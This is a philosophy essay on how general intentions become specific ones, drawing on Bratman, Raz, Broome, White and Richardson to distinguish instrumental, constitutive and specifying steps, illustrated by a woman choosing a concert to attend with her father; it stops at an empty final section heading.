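# Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Reasoning from General to Specific Intentions

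## What happens when a general intention becomes a specific one?

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, rather than about what is the case. Much of it begins from something a person has already decided. Someone who has decided to become a lawyer, or to see more of her father, cannot act on that decision directly, since nothing she could do this afternoon would amount to becoming a lawyer. She has to make further, more specific decisions until she reaches something she can simply do. Philosophers usually call this means-end reasoning, or instrumental reasoning, in which a person has an end and looks for a means to it. That description fits some of the steps well, but it fits others only if "means" is used much more broadly than usual.

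Maya, for instance, intends to go to a concert with her father on Friday. She decides to take the bus because it will get her to the hall. She also has to choose among several concerts, which requires her to think about what she was hoping for in the first place, perhaps a grand occasion or an evening when the two of them can talk in the interval. On Friday she listens to the first movement because she is there for the concert. Listening is part of going to a concert, whereas the bus was a means of getting there. On Sundays Maya plays in an amateur quartet, which has no audience and no plans for one. She plays for the sake of playing, and much of what she does from bar to bar she does because she wants to play the piece well.

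### Intentions, ends and means

An intention is a settled commitment to do something, stronger than a want, and it guides both action and further reasoning. In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) points out that he can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish his paper today, even though he knows he cannot do both. If he intended to do both, knowing this, he would be open to criticism. A person can also have an intention before acting on it. For example, she may intend to write a book review before she has opened the book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show what Donald Davidson's early theory of action left out, an omission Davidson later recognized.

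An end is whatever an agent intends or aims at, even if it is a step towards something else. Getting to the hall by half past seven, for example, is an end of Maya's while she reads the bus timetable. A final end is one that a person holds for its own sake. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe traced ends by asking "Why?" of an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* gives the example of someone chopping nuts, where the answer is that he is making a salad. On this view, an action is a series of steps towards a stopping point, which is its end.

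A means, in the narrow sense, is an action that someone takes because it helps to cause, enable or protect a distinct end. In the broad sense, it is anything that helps to bring an end about, including by being part of it. Maya's bus ride is a means in both senses, while her listening to the first movement is a means only in the broad sense.

Bratman uses the broad sense when he writes of a "necessary constitutive means". He imagines that he intends to shoot a jump shot in basketball and knows that he will have to stop on his left foot to do it. The stop is part of the shot. Bratman argues that a skilled player need not intend the stop, because people tend to form intentions at a level of detail that suits their skills. The player may well still stop on that foot intentionally, most clearly when he notices it as he shoots and has some reason to care, such as a recent injury, even though he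 had no separate intention to do it.

To distinguish what a person intends from what she only does knowingly, Bratman looks at what she goes on to reason about. A runner who expects a marathon to wear down his sneakers does not look for ways to wear them down, which is a sign that he does not intend it. If he intends to reach the track by nine in order to run, he will think about how to get there by nine. So a side effect that a person merely foresees is not a means in either sense, however certain it is.

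Maya's move from the concert to the bus is an *instrumental step*, from an intended end to a means in the narrow sense. When she works out what sort of concert it should be, she takes a *specifying step*, from a vague or general end to a more determinate version of that end. Her move from going to the concert to listening to the first movement is a *constitutive step*, from an end to an action that is part of achieving it or counts as achieving it. The quartet is an *activity valued for its own sake*, whose point lies in doing it well and not only in a result it produces.

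### Plans with gaps in them

*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which settle some matters and leave others for the person to fill in later. It describes plans as "intentions writ large" (quoted in Makowski, 2016). *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) regards Bratman's account of intentions for the future as the most influential one, and gives the example of a trip to Japan. Makowski can intend to go next month without knowing when he will buy the tickets or which hotel he will book, but he does need to see that he must check his schedule before buying anything. Some undertakings, such as having children or becoming a lawyer, are too large for anyone to plan completely at the outset.

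Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for intending things in advance rather than deciding everything on the spot. Deliberation takes time and effort, so it helps to do some of it before the moment of action. People also need to coordinate, both with others and with themselves at other times. For example, Maya's father can book his train because she has settled on Friday. Bratman calls the ability to settle on coordinating plans a kind of universal means, since it helps people pursue very different goals.

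People also have practical reasons for leaving gaps in their plans. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988), which turned the theory into a design for computer agents, observes that people cannot foresee everything and that a detailed plan for the distant future will often turn out to be wasted work. It distinguishes two sorts of gap. A plan is temporally partial when it covers some periods and not others. For example, a woman may have planned her lecture, her errand at the bookstore and her meeting, but not the time between the meeting and fetching her child from school. A plan is structurally partial when it sets an end but leaves open how to reach it. The same woman may have decided to pick up a book without choosing a route to the shop or a card to pay with.

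Once a person has a partial plan, two demands apply to how she completes it. First, her intentions should be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, so that, roughly, she could carry them all out together in a world where those beliefs are true. Bratman calls this strong consistency and holds that it applies other things being equal. Second, means-end coherence requires her to intend what she believes she must intend in order to achieve an intended end. In Bratman's version, she must have filled in as much of the plan as she believes is *now* required. Maya can therefore put off planning the bus trip until Friday afternoon, but she cannot put off the tickets that long if the hall is selling out. The jump shot is also compatible with means-end coherence, because the player believes that he must stop on his left foot, but not that he must form an intention to do so.

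Bratman illustrates the two demands with a journey home. He intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he needs to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without considering its comfort or price. He could still take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he weighs their speed and convenience against their cost in the ordinary way. His earlier intentions set the problem and ruled out some solutions, and he chooses among the rest on the basis of his desires and beliefs. On this account, prior intentions supply what he calls framework reasons, a different basic kind of reason from desires and beliefs. The force of framework reasons ultimately comes from how well the habit of planning as a whole serves a person's rational desires.

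The consistency demand applies to intentions, but Bratman argues that it does not apply to everything people do intentionally. He imagines playing two linked video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows that he cannot hit both, but each target is hard to hit and either would bring a reward, so it is sensible to try for each. Suppose he hits the first by skill, in the way he was trying to. He has then hit it intentionally. But if he intended to hit it, then by symmetry he also intended to hit the second, and he had two intentions that he knew he could not carry out together. That would be irrational, and he was not being irrational. He must therefore have intended something more guarded, perhaps to hit each target if he could. The argument assumes that he intentionally hit that particular target, and not merely one of the two. Bratman has a fair case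 for this, since he was watching that target and adjusting his aim to it. If he is right, we cannot infer a person's intentions directly from her intentional actions. Maya may listen to the first movement intentionally without ever having formed an intention about that movement.

Plans would be of little use if people reconsidered them constantly. Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which a person has no general reason to stand by once her view of the situation proves wrong. Bratman thinks this underrates how much other plans can come to depend on an intention. If he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, he might arrive to find the tickets more expensive than he expected, or hear of a string quartet playing nearby. Thinking it through again might change his mind, but the gain might be too small to justify the effort, and in that case it is reasonable to go in. People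 can't work this out every time, so they rely on habits about when to reconsider, and Bratman judges the particular case largely by whether the habit is a good one to have. Makowski objects that this treats single intentions and whole plans alike, although plans are more complex. He would add a norm of flexibility, so that a planner in unsettled surroundings can drop parts of a plan.

### From a concert to a particular trio

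In his 1992 paper, Bratman says that people fill in their plans with "means, preliminary steps, and the like". The phrase "and the like" is broad. Elsewhere he distinguishes two kinds of reasoning, one from an end to a means and the other from a general intention to a more specific one. In his example of the second, someone who intends to go to a concert comes to intend to hear a particular trio.

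Suppose Maya settles on a trio too. If she hears the trio on Friday, she has thereby been to a concert on Friday. If she takes the bus, she still has to attend a concert, and there may not be one when she gets to the hall. Hearing the trio is one way to fulfill her general intention, while the bus ride is a separate event that makes it easier to fulfill.

In other respects the two steps behave alike, which is presumably why a theory of planning can handle them together. When a bus breaks down, Maya still intends to go to the concert and needs another way there. When the trio cancels, she still intends to go to a concert and needs to find another one. Bratman and colleagues say that when an agent gives up a smaller plan inside a larger one, the larger plan becomes incomplete and the agent has to start reasoning again. Both steps also narrow what she can consistently do. A plan to spend all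 one's cash at lunch is compatible with a plan to buy a book, since one could use a credit card, but not with a plan to buy the book with cash. Likewise, Maya can intend to go to *some* concert on Friday and still agree to meet a friend for a drink at six, until she picks a concert that starts at six.

Maya's choice can be harder than that of Bratman's traveller, who already knows that a good way to the airport is quick, convenient and cheap. His only difficulty is that the cab and the bus do not do equally well on each count. Some specifying steps are no harder than his. If the trio plays the same programme on Friday at six and again at eight, Maya may just pick one, and Bratman allows that people sometimes settle between options they find equally attractive. But when she asks which concert would be the right kind of evening, she is partly asking what she should be looking for. Consistency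 and coherence require her to settle on something by Friday that fits with the rest of her week. They do not determine what would make the evening the right one, so a bad answer that fits her diary meets these demands as well as a better one.

Not every specific intention comes from a general one. Bratman and colleagues allow that a change in an agent's surroundings can lead her to think of an option that is not a means to anything she already intends. For example, Maya might not have thought of going to a concert until she saw the poster.

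The label "means-end reasoning" hides these differences because people explain nearly all of these steps with "in order to". Maya is on the bus in order to go to the concert, she chose the trio in order to give her father a good evening, and she is sitting still in order to hear the slow movement. The theory of planning uses similarly general words. Bratman and colleagues treat both the route to the bookstore and the choice of credit card as questions about means, although the route only gets the buyer to the shop, while paying is part of buying. Bratman's later *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) also describes partial plans as posing "problems of means". Calling a step a means suggests testing how well it promotes the end and whether something else would promote it as well with less time, money or effort. This test is right for the bus. If a neighbour offers a lift that is just as quick and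 costs nothing, Maya loses nothing by taking it. She cannot apply the test to the choice of concert until she has said more about what the evening is for. It gives odd results for the first movement, since skipping it would save time only by leaving her with less of the concert. And on Sunday a recording would produce a better performance of the same quartet with no effort from anyone, but Maya would have no use for it.

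## What makes a step instrumental?

Maya intends to be at the concert on Friday and believes that the bus will help her get there. From this intention and belief, she reasons to a further intention, to take the bus in order to get to the concert. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, gives instrumental reasoning in general the same form. Someone who intends to bring about peace, and believes that disarmament would help, comes to intend disarmament in order to promote peace. Sylvan complains that philosophers often leave out "in order to promote peace" and treat the conclusion as a plain intention to disarm. But Maya could also take the bus for the view of the river, without having reasoned from the concert at all.

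Sylvan uses "means" more strictly than most. For Sylvan, going to the park is not a means of flying a kite, because it only puts a person in a position to fly one. The same presumably goes for Maya's bus ride to the hall. This usage is stricter even than the narrow sense of "means", which includes actions that enable a distinct end as well as actions that cause it. Maya's ride is a means in that narrow sense. Joseph Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, sees no need to separate means from preconditions and calls them all facilitating steps. Before he can travel to Oxford, he has to stop writing, get out of his chair and put on his shoes, and he may have to buy petrol or a train ticket, though none of this is part of going to Oxford.

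A means is necessary if the end cannot come about without it, and sufficient if it would bring the end about by itself. Many means people take are neither. Maya could go by taxi, so the bus is not necessary, and it is not sufficient because she also needs a ticket. The bus ride is part of a course of action that would be sufficient as a whole.

The difference affects what she is rationally required to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone who intends to go to Alaska and knows that flying would get him there. He can refuse to fly without being irrational, since he may intend to go by sea. Way concludes in *Instrumental Rationality* that we have to take any necessary means to our ends and some sufficient means, but not always the most efficient one. A traveller from London to Paris might sensibly choose a slower route over flying because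 it passes some friends.

### When is it irrational not to intend the means?

A means-end coherent person has to intend something she believes is necessary for her end only if she believes she will not achieve the end without intending it. A dentist who intends to remove a tooth may believe that she cannot do it without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, because she expects to remove the tooth whether she intends the pain or not. She does have to intend to use her instruments, since she will not remove the tooth otherwise. *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* (Broome 2005) makes the same point about the Queen, who intends to catch a plane at ten and believes that she will catch it only if she is awake at six. She also intends to get up at five to feed the corgis, so she will be awake at six anyway and can be rational without intending to be awake then.

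The belief also has to be about intending the means *now*. A new doctoral student believes that she will get her degree only if, once the dissertation is finished, she intends to submit the final paperwork. She can leave that intention for later, because she trusts herself to form it when the time comes. With both corrections, the condition is this:

> At a given time, a person is means-end incoherent if she intends to E, believes that she will E only if she intends at that time to M, and does not intend to M.

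Maya can therefore leave the bus trip unplanned for most of the week. But at seven on Friday the last bus that would get her to the concert is about to leave, and she believes she will miss the concert unless she now intends to catch the bus. If she still intends to go to the concert but does not intend to catch the bus, she is incoherent.

Raz has noted that the condition is narrow enough that people may rarely meet it. His example of the failure is a woman who has resolved to buy a car. She knows that she cannot buy it without making an offer, but says she never intends to make one. Her thinking has gone wrong whether or not the car is worth buying. Raz describes this as a malfunction in how she responds to reasons, and he denies that there is a distinct instrumental kind of rationality.

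Uncertainty makes the condition harder to apply. Suppose a man believes that he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he is unwilling to do, but thinks there is a very small chance of making it by bicycle. He might seem entitled to go on intending to arrive on time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he has arriving on time as a goal but does not strictly intend it. Similarly, Bratman's player with two video games tries for each target without intending to hit both.

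### How do reasons pass from ends to means?

A person can be coherent and have no good reason for anything she is doing. In *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, Stephen White imagines that Carla is committed to destroying Ralph's reputation. It would be irrational of her to keep that intention and pass up every chance to act on it, but this gives her no reason to spread malicious rumours about him, since she could also become coherent by dropping the intention.

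The usual view is that a reason to take a means comes from the reasons for the end, which "transmit" to the means. In *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, Kiesewetter and Gertken call a reason for an action instrumental when it exists because the action is a means to something else there is reason to do. For example, a person has reason to visit the dentist because the visit is a means to avoiding toothache.

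Raz states the connection as his facilitative principle. When someone has an undefeated reason to do something (one that no competing reason defeats), she has reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the plans open to her that would facilitate it. If Raz has such a reason to be in Oxford, he has reason to drive, take the train, or beg a lift from a friend, whether or not he intends to go. Raz defends this with the case of Annabel, who cares only about her career and has not made it one of her ends to feed her two-year-old properly. She still has reason to feed the child, so it would be very odd to say that she has no reason to buy food. However, Raz thinks that a person's reason to take the individual steps in a plan is only conditional. It holds while she is pursuing the plan and the plan is still reasonably likely to work.

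The words "any one" raise a problem if they mean "each". Broome points out that someone with a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon could do so by eating the lunch in front of him or by killing himself. If his reason gave him a reason for each of these, he would have some reason to kill himself, and Broome thinks he plainly has none. Broome took Raz to mean something weaker than "each", but according to Kiesewetter and Gertken, Raz's reply shows that he did mean "each". Defenders of such principles can say that the reason exists but is so heavily outweighed that mentioning it sounds absurd. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that the reasons for saving a thousand valuable paintings massively outweigh the reasons for saving one other, yet it sounds perfectly natural to say that there is a reason to save the one. This is a good objection, because it shows that the oddity of Broome's example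 must come from something other than the reason's being outweighed.

Even when a step is necessary to an end, a reason to pursue the end may not be an equally strong reason to take the step. In an example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, an editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He ought to review it, and to do so he must accept the commission. But if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch is in the same position, except that he will probably write his. Dispatch seems to have more reason to accept than Procrastinate, who perhaps ought to decline.

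Benjamin Kiesewetter has defended the opposite verdict, that Procrastinate ought to accept. If Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, but also ought to decline because he won't write it, then he cannot do everything he ought to do, and Kiesewetter holds that no one is ever in that position. White (2016), in *Transmission Failures*, replies that this defence needs both that principle and another about how reasons transmit, in an unqualified form that we should not accept. The dispute is partly about whether to advise people on the assumption that they will do the rest of what they should. The case suggests that a step can be indispensable and still do very little good. Stegenga requires any account to say that reasons pass to a means only if the means makes the end more probable.

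The second counterexample involves a chain of means. For a display about Marie Antoinette, Kenny has reason to make two things, a loaf and a cake. To bake both he must bake a loaf, so he has reason to do that. One way to bake a loaf is to bake a giant one, which uses all the flour. If reasons pass along each link of the chain, he has reason to bake the giant loaf, even though he then cannot bake the cake. Kiesewetter and Gertken discuss a worse example, in which a reason to make a friend happy leads to a reason to buy him a present, then to steal the money for it, and then to kill him. They avoid the result by letting reasons pass only from final reasons, which do not themselves depend on something being a means. Baking the giant loaf is not a means to baking both the loaf *and* the cake, so Kenny's reason to bake both gives him no reason to bake the giant loaf. Maya has to reason in the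 same way about a taxi that would serve her nearer end of getting to the hall but use up the money for her ticket, which would prevent her from hearing the concert.

A step can also help cause the end and still be pointless. In another case from the encyclopedia, a doctor is sure to give a patient a drug that will relieve his pain. A second drug would neutralize the first and then combine with it to form a third substance, which would relieve the pain instead. Giving the second drug would help cause the relief, but the doctor would seem to have no reason to give it, however little trouble it was.

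### Can an intention create a reason?

If intending an end gave a person a reason to take the means, she could create reasons just by deciding to do something. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. White imagines deciding, for no good reason, to rotate the square tiles in his bathroom by ninety degrees, which wouldn't change how they look or work. To do it, he has to tear up the tiles, turn them and stick them down again. If his decision gave him a reason to take each of these steps, it would give him a reason to do the whole project, because the project consists only of these steps.

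One could reply that the decision does create a reason, but that the project's silliness outweighs it. White answers that whether an end is worth adopting depends partly on what a person would have to do to achieve it. If adopting the end changed her reasons for doing those things, she would have to know whether she had adopted it before she could work out whether to adopt it.

Broome and others respond to bootstrapping with a "wide-scope" requirement, which applies to a combination of attitudes. A person must not combine intending an end and believing that a means is necessary for it with failing to intend the means, but she can avoid this combination by giving up the end. Broome argues that even if she has a reason to comply with this requirement, it does not follow that she has a reason to take the means. He compares that inference to a fallacy about necessity. Necessarily, if Tom is a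 bachelor, he is unmarried, but it does not follow from Tom's being a bachelor that he is necessarily unmarried. Raz objects that taking the means is one way of complying with the requirement, and that people have reason to do what complies with their reasons. Broome's lunch example counts against this, since a reason to do one or the other of two things need not be a reason to do each of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* raises another difficulty for wide-scope requirements. It describes a ruler who cannot give up his intention to stay in power, or his belief that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. He can therefore comply only by intending the killing. If he ought to comply, and people ought to take the necessary means to what they ought to do, then he ought to intend the killing. Bratman answers that people have reason to be coherent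 because they have reason to govern themselves, and that this reason lapses when someone cannot revise his end. But a ruler who did not know that he could not revise his end might still deliberate carefully and govern himself, so the answer may not cover every case.

White sets this debate aside because he wants to know what reasons people have for taking means, and coherence does not settle that. Deriving those reasons from the end avoids bootstrapping, but he thinks it leaves a gap. In his example, he has a free afternoon in Chicago and could visit his friend Gilly, north across the river, or see a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Both would be good ways to spend the afternoon, but he has time for only one. He has sufficient reason to visit Gilly, and he must cross the river to do so. But if he has decided to see the exhibition, crossing the river would waste energy, and it is hard to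 see how he has any reason to do it.

Niko Kolodny and John Brunero would say that his intention matters as evidence. Because he intends to see the exhibition, he can expect that walking south will lead to his seeing it and that walking north will probably not lead to his visiting Gilly. White objects that this allows a milder form of bootstrapping. Suppose he has somewhat better reasons to visit Gilly but chooses the exhibition anyway. On the evidential view, he could then have more reason to walk south than north just because he made the worse choice, since that choice makes only the walk south likely to be useful.

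White's own proposal changes what a person has a reason to do. If she has a reason to E, and must M in order to E, then she has a reason to M-in-order-to-E. White has a reason to walk-north-in-order-to-visit-Gilly, whatever he intends. If he walks north with no intention of visiting her, he has not done what he had a reason to do. Similarly, if a meeting starts at nine, an employee has a reason to arrive shortly before nine. Arriving then entails arriving before noon, but she does not act on her reason by arriving at eleven. The proposal also avoids bootstrapping, since a pointless end still gives no reason for anything.

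When a means is not necessary, like Maya's bus, White asks whether the step is part of a course of action that would be sufficient for the end, and whether she could skip it and do equally well. If the step is not superfluous, she has a reason to take it in order to reach the end by that route. His example is making a dinner reservation as one step in thanking a friend by taking him out, even though sending a card would also have thanked him.

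The hardest case for White comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A doctor can relieve a dying patient's pain only with a lethal dose, and the patient wants it, but the doctor would be giving it out of revenge. It seems absurd that her motive should remove the reason to give the drug. White replies that she still has a reason to give-the-drug-in-order-to-provide-relief, and that if she does this she will give the drug. This is consistent, but it means that the vengeful doctor has not done what the patient's pain gave her reason to do, even though he gets relief. White also admits that he has no general principle for weighing efficiency and risk, so his proposal does not determine how much less reason Procrastinate has than Dispatch if both would sincerely accept in order to write the review. The proposal's main advantage is that it fits the reasoning Sylvan describes, where a person concludes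 by intending to take the means for the sake of the end.

### Four tests

The four tests below for recognizing an instrumental step are compiled from the literature, as none of these philosophers offers a checklist. The tests work best together.

*Could the step succeed and the end still fail?* Raz can get out of his chair and never reach Oxford. Maya can catch the bus, arrive on time and find that the pianist is ill. This shows that taking the bus is not itself a way of going to a concert, whereas hearing a trio would be. It does not show that the step lies outside the end, because part of the end can also succeed when the whole fails. Maya could hear the first movement and then have to leave when the fire alarm goes off.

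*Would anything else with the same effect do as well?* Raz's principle gives no reason to choose between the train and the lift to Oxford unless they differ in drawbacks or other benefits. Maya has no reason to insist on the bus if a taxi would get her there as cheaply and comfortably. The comparison has to include side effects. The traveller to Paris who wants to see friends on the way would not accept just any route, because he has a second end and the slower route is a means to that end too.

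A purely instrumental step gets all its value from what it does for the end. If Maya is catching the bus only to get to a concert and the hall cancels it, she has no reason left to catch the bus. If she also enjoys the ride, she still has a reason to take it. Something's value can also depend on something else without being instrumental. Sylvan describes a person who values a scarf because it is a token of a friendship, though she rarely wears it and has warmer ones. The scarf's value to her depends on the friendship, but it isn't instrumental because she isn't using the scarf to bring the friendship about.

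*Does choosing the means leave the content of the end unchanged?* Whether Maya picks the bus or the taxi, she is going to the same concert. Sylvan contrasts this with someone who wants to order something light and vegetarian, sees that there is only one such salad, and decides that it would be very nice. He now wants that salad for its own sake, so his end has become more definite. Maya might also give up on the concert if every way of getting there turned out to be too expensive, but she would be deciding that the end was not worth its cost, without changing its content.

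On an ordinary Friday the bus passes all four tests, but the result depends on why she takes it. Suppose her father's train gets in early, and she chooses the bus over a quicker taxi because it gives them another half hour to talk on the way to the hall. The ride is still a means of getting to the concert, but it is also part of the time with her father that she was hoping for. A taxi would no longer do as well, and if they arrived to find the concert cancelled, she would not think of the ride as wasted.

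## How does one reason from a vague end to a more definite one?

Maya cannot choose between the bus and a taxi until she has chosen a concert, because the concert determines which hall she is going to. *Specificationism* (Millgram, 2008) describes a much more expensive version of her problem. During the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and the company Matra Transport invested about half a billion francs in Aramis, a guided transport system that would take each passenger to a chosen destination without changes or stops. Someone who spends hours in traffic may well want it built, but Millgram asks "build what?", because no supplier can bid on a part until the designers have finished deciding what they want.

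In *An Interview with Elijah Millgram*, Millgram complains that nearly everyone assumes that working out what to do means working out how to reach a goal. Aristotle said that we deliberate about means and not about ends. Aurel Kolnai contradicted him in the title of an essay, "Deliberation Is of Ends". Millgram (2001) reprinted it in *Varieties of Practical Reasoning*, just before an essay by David Wiggins. Kolnai's title is appealing because even choosing a means can involve weighing ends. If Maya hesitates between the bus and the taxi, it is because she also cares about money and time with her father, so she is partly deciding how much her various ends matter.

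Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, reads Aristotle more generously, taking the phrase "toward the end" to cover both means, such as putting on a cloak against the cold, and things that in themselves count as realizing the end. On this reading, Aristotle saw finding and specifying the end as partly an intellectual problem, which people can get wrong.

### What counts as a specification?

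Henry Richardson named specification and developed the most detailed theory of it. In *Specifying ends*, a chapter of his book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, Richardson (1994) admits that "deliberation is of ends" could be a purely verbal victory, because people may change their ends while deliberating without doing so rationally. He therefore needs to say what kind of change he means and what makes it rational.

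Richardson's theory has had most of its influence in medical ethics, where doctors often face two principles that conflict. For example, when a patient refuses a treatment that would benefit him, respecting his autonomy means failing to do him good. Richardson proposes making the principles more definite. The doctor might add a clause about whether the patient is competent to refuse, and another about how large and how certain the benefit is. With the right clauses, the two principles may become compatible. Richardson prefers this method to deducing the answer from a rule, because he thinks that the norms we start from are not strictly universal and so cannot support the deduction. He also prefers it to weighing the two principles by intuition. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, quotes his complaint that the trouble with intuitive weighing is "its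 arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding".

Furlan takes three conditions from a paper that Richardson published in 1995. They apply to norms, but Richardson means the relation to hold between ends as well:

> Norm A specifies norm B if (1) anything that satisfies A also satisfies B, when both are read as having no exceptions; (2) A adds substantive clauses to B, and does not just rearrange B's logical form or make an exception to it; and (3) these clauses are relevant to B.

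According to Richardson's 1990 paper, the clauses can indicate what a person is to do, where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom, or how she is to pursue or conceive of an end.

Maya's general end is to go to a concert with her father on Friday. Going with him to the trio's concert that day meets all three conditions. Taking him to dinner fails the first, because she could do that without going to a concert. "Go to a concert, unless it rains" fails the second, because it only makes an exception. "Go to a concert in a building with an even street number" fails the third, unless the number matters to someone.

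### Maya chooses a concert

Suppose there are three concerts on Friday. An orchestra and choir are performing in the large hall from eight until about a quarter to eleven. The trio is playing in a small hall from half past seven until soon after nine. A local school is giving a free recital, also at half past seven. Maya has a second end, to have an early night, because she starts work at six on Saturday.

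When Maya first had the idea, she pictured the large hall, so her two ends seem to conflict. *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality* gives the ordinary response to such a conflict. Someone who cannot swim in a race and watch a soccer match at the same time will give up one or the other. Likewise, Maya could give up the concert or the sleep.

Instead, she asks what she was hoping for from the evening. She remembers that the last time they went to the large hall, they spent the interval queuing for drinks and hardly spoke. She had enjoyed the music, but what she has been looking forward to this week is talking to him. She might not have realized this without the two programmes in front of her. She therefore settles on a concert in a small hall with an unhurried interval, which adds clauses about where and how.

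Then she does the same with the early night, which was also vague. She needs enough sleep to get through a morning's work, and for that she can be in bed by half past ten instead of nine. Her two ends no longer conflict, because the trio finishes soon after nine and she can hear it with her father and still be in bed on time.

Maya had a reason besides her bedtime to prefer the small hall. If she had chosen the trio only because it finished early, she would still have removed the conflict, but she might have ended up at a concert that neither of them enjoyed. Choosing the trio also means missing a grand occasion. If grandeur had been what she most wanted, the choice would have been closer to giving up her end than to specifying it.

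Richardson says that specification can often resolve conflicts, but not always. If the orchestra's concert were the only one on Friday, Maya could redescribe an early night as one that ends before dawn, but she would still be tired at work.

Maya can stop specifying her end once she knows enough to act. Furlan quotes Richardson as saying that when norms are specific enough for the context, "it will be sufficiently obvious what ought to be done". Maya has not yet chosen seats, but she no longer has to think about what the evening is for.

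### Why the chance of success does not rank the concerts

A good way to choose between two routes to the hall is to ask which is more likely to get her there on time. It would be convenient if she could choose a concert in the same way, but Richardson's first condition prevents this. Let G be the general end of going to a concert with her father on Friday, and let S₁, S₂ and S₃ be going with him to the orchestra, the trio and the recital. Whichever of these she achieves, she also achieves G, so

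P(G | S₁) = P(G | S₂) = P(G | S₃) = 1.

The three concerts tie, but they may still differ in how likely she is to get in. Suppose she has a 95% chance of getting seats at the recital and an 80% chance at the trio. If she can try for only one, the recital gives her the better chance of going to a concert. She should take this into account, especially if missing out would be a disaster. But it would be strange for her to choose the recital on this basis without asking whether they would enjoy it.

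Adding a clause to an end also never makes success more likely. Whatever Maya does on Friday, the probability that she hears the trio with her father cannot be higher than the probability that she hears some concert with him. If she wanted only the best chance of achieving her ends, she should keep them as vague as possible. She makes them more definite because she can't act on them otherwise, and because some ways of achieving them are better than others.

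One could object that Maya's real end is a *good* evening with her father, and that the trio is more likely than the recital to produce one. If she already knows what would make the evening good, this is right, and her choice is much like choosing a bus. But she began without knowing whether a good evening meant a grand one or a quiet one. Until she has some view about that, it isn't clear what outcome the trio is supposed to make more likely. Some formal models treat her as uncertain about a preference she already has, which assumes that there was a definite preference to find.

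### Picking a seat and keeping two plans open

Once Maya has settled on the trio, she finds two pairs of seats left, in the same row and at the same price. She can choose between them without thinking further about her ends. Ferrero (2016), in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, describes someone who wants one of two cookies on a tray and does not care which. He can intend to take one or the other. This intention is enough to bring him to the tray, and once he is there it rules out taking neither, as Buridan's ass did when it starved between two bales of hay. He does not need a further intention to take the left cookie, only an ability to pick, and Ferrero allows that any psychological or physiological mechanism that moves his hand will do.

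This works when the options don't require different preparations and the choice makes no lasting difference. Ferrero extends the analysis to more serious options that a person cannot rank because they are incommensurable. If she expects to be unable to rank them until the moment of choice, *as a planner* she can only settle on doing one or the other. He adds that she may have other resources for choosing. Specification is plausibly one of them, since thinking about what the evening was for gave Maya a reason to prefer the trio when the two programmes alone did not.

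She might instead have postponed the decision while preparing for both. Ferrero imagines that he intends to go to either a conference in Italy or a festival in Austria, which take place at the same time. He isn't indifferent between them, because he expects to learn which is better, perhaps by hearing that his archenemy will be at one of them. He intends to pursue both trips until he can tell which is better or can no longer keep both open. He will then continue with the better one, or just pick one if he still can't tell. Ferrero calls this a pro-tempore (for the time being) disjunctive intention.

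Unlike the person with the cookies, he has to keep both options open, which may be burdensome if they need different preparations. Maya would be in his position if she reserved seats for both the orchestra and the trio until her father could say how tired he was. Ferrero warns that people can abuse this kind of plan to put off choosing, and then face the same choice later in a worse position.

The same specific action can come from picking or from specifying. In *Intention and entailment*, Pruss (2022) imagines that Alice intends to hit Bob with a stick. She may simply want to hit him and use a stick because it is to hand. Pruss regards hitting him with the stick as a means to hitting him in that case. Or she may be punishing him for hitting a defenceless person with a stick, and want the punishment to match. Hitting him with a stick is then not a means to hitting him, because she had no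 separate intention to hit him. Maya would have been like Alice in the first case if she had taken the first tickets on the website. We can tell the difference by asking what Maya would do if the trio cancelled. If she had picked the concert at random, she could go to the orchestra instead, provided she could do without the sleep. If she had specified her end, she would look for another quiet concert or suggest a different evening.

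### Does rationality require people to fill in their plans?

Means-end coherence lets Maya put off choosing a concert until she believes she has to choose. It is less clear whether rationality requires her to keep working on her plan in the meantime.

Brian Hedden argues in *Reasons Without Persons* that a theory of rationality does not need norms for reasoning over time, because norms for a person's attitudes at a single moment can explain everything that needs explaining. Snedegar (2017) argues in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* that there should be at least one norm for reasoning over time, which is to fill in the details of one's coarse-grained or partial plans.

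Suppose Maya decides on Monday to go to a concert and gives it no further thought until Thursday. Until then she is coherent, because nothing has to be settled yet. On Thursday she realizes that she will go only if she chooses a concert now, but she can't face choosing, so she drops the plan. She is still coherent, because she has given up the end. If we examine her attitudes one moment at a time, we may find nothing wrong with them, even though she had days to work on her plan and did nothing. A norm that requires people to fill in their plans would explain what was wrong.

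Someone who accepts only momentary norms could reply that Maya had good reason on Monday to think about the concert soon, and that her mistake was to ignore that reason then. Snedegar also explores an approach of this kind, and Hedden (2017), in *Replies to Döring and Eker, Snedegar and Lenman*, responds to the argument. The momentary view explains missed deadlines well but seems to explain the reasoning itself less well. If Maya woke up on Wednesday and found that she intended to hear the trio, her attitudes could be coherent, but she would not have reached that intention by reasoning.

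Like means-end coherence, the norm would have to allow for some delay. It also doesn't specify how well she has to choose, so she could comply by picking something from the programme at random.

### What makes one specification better than another?

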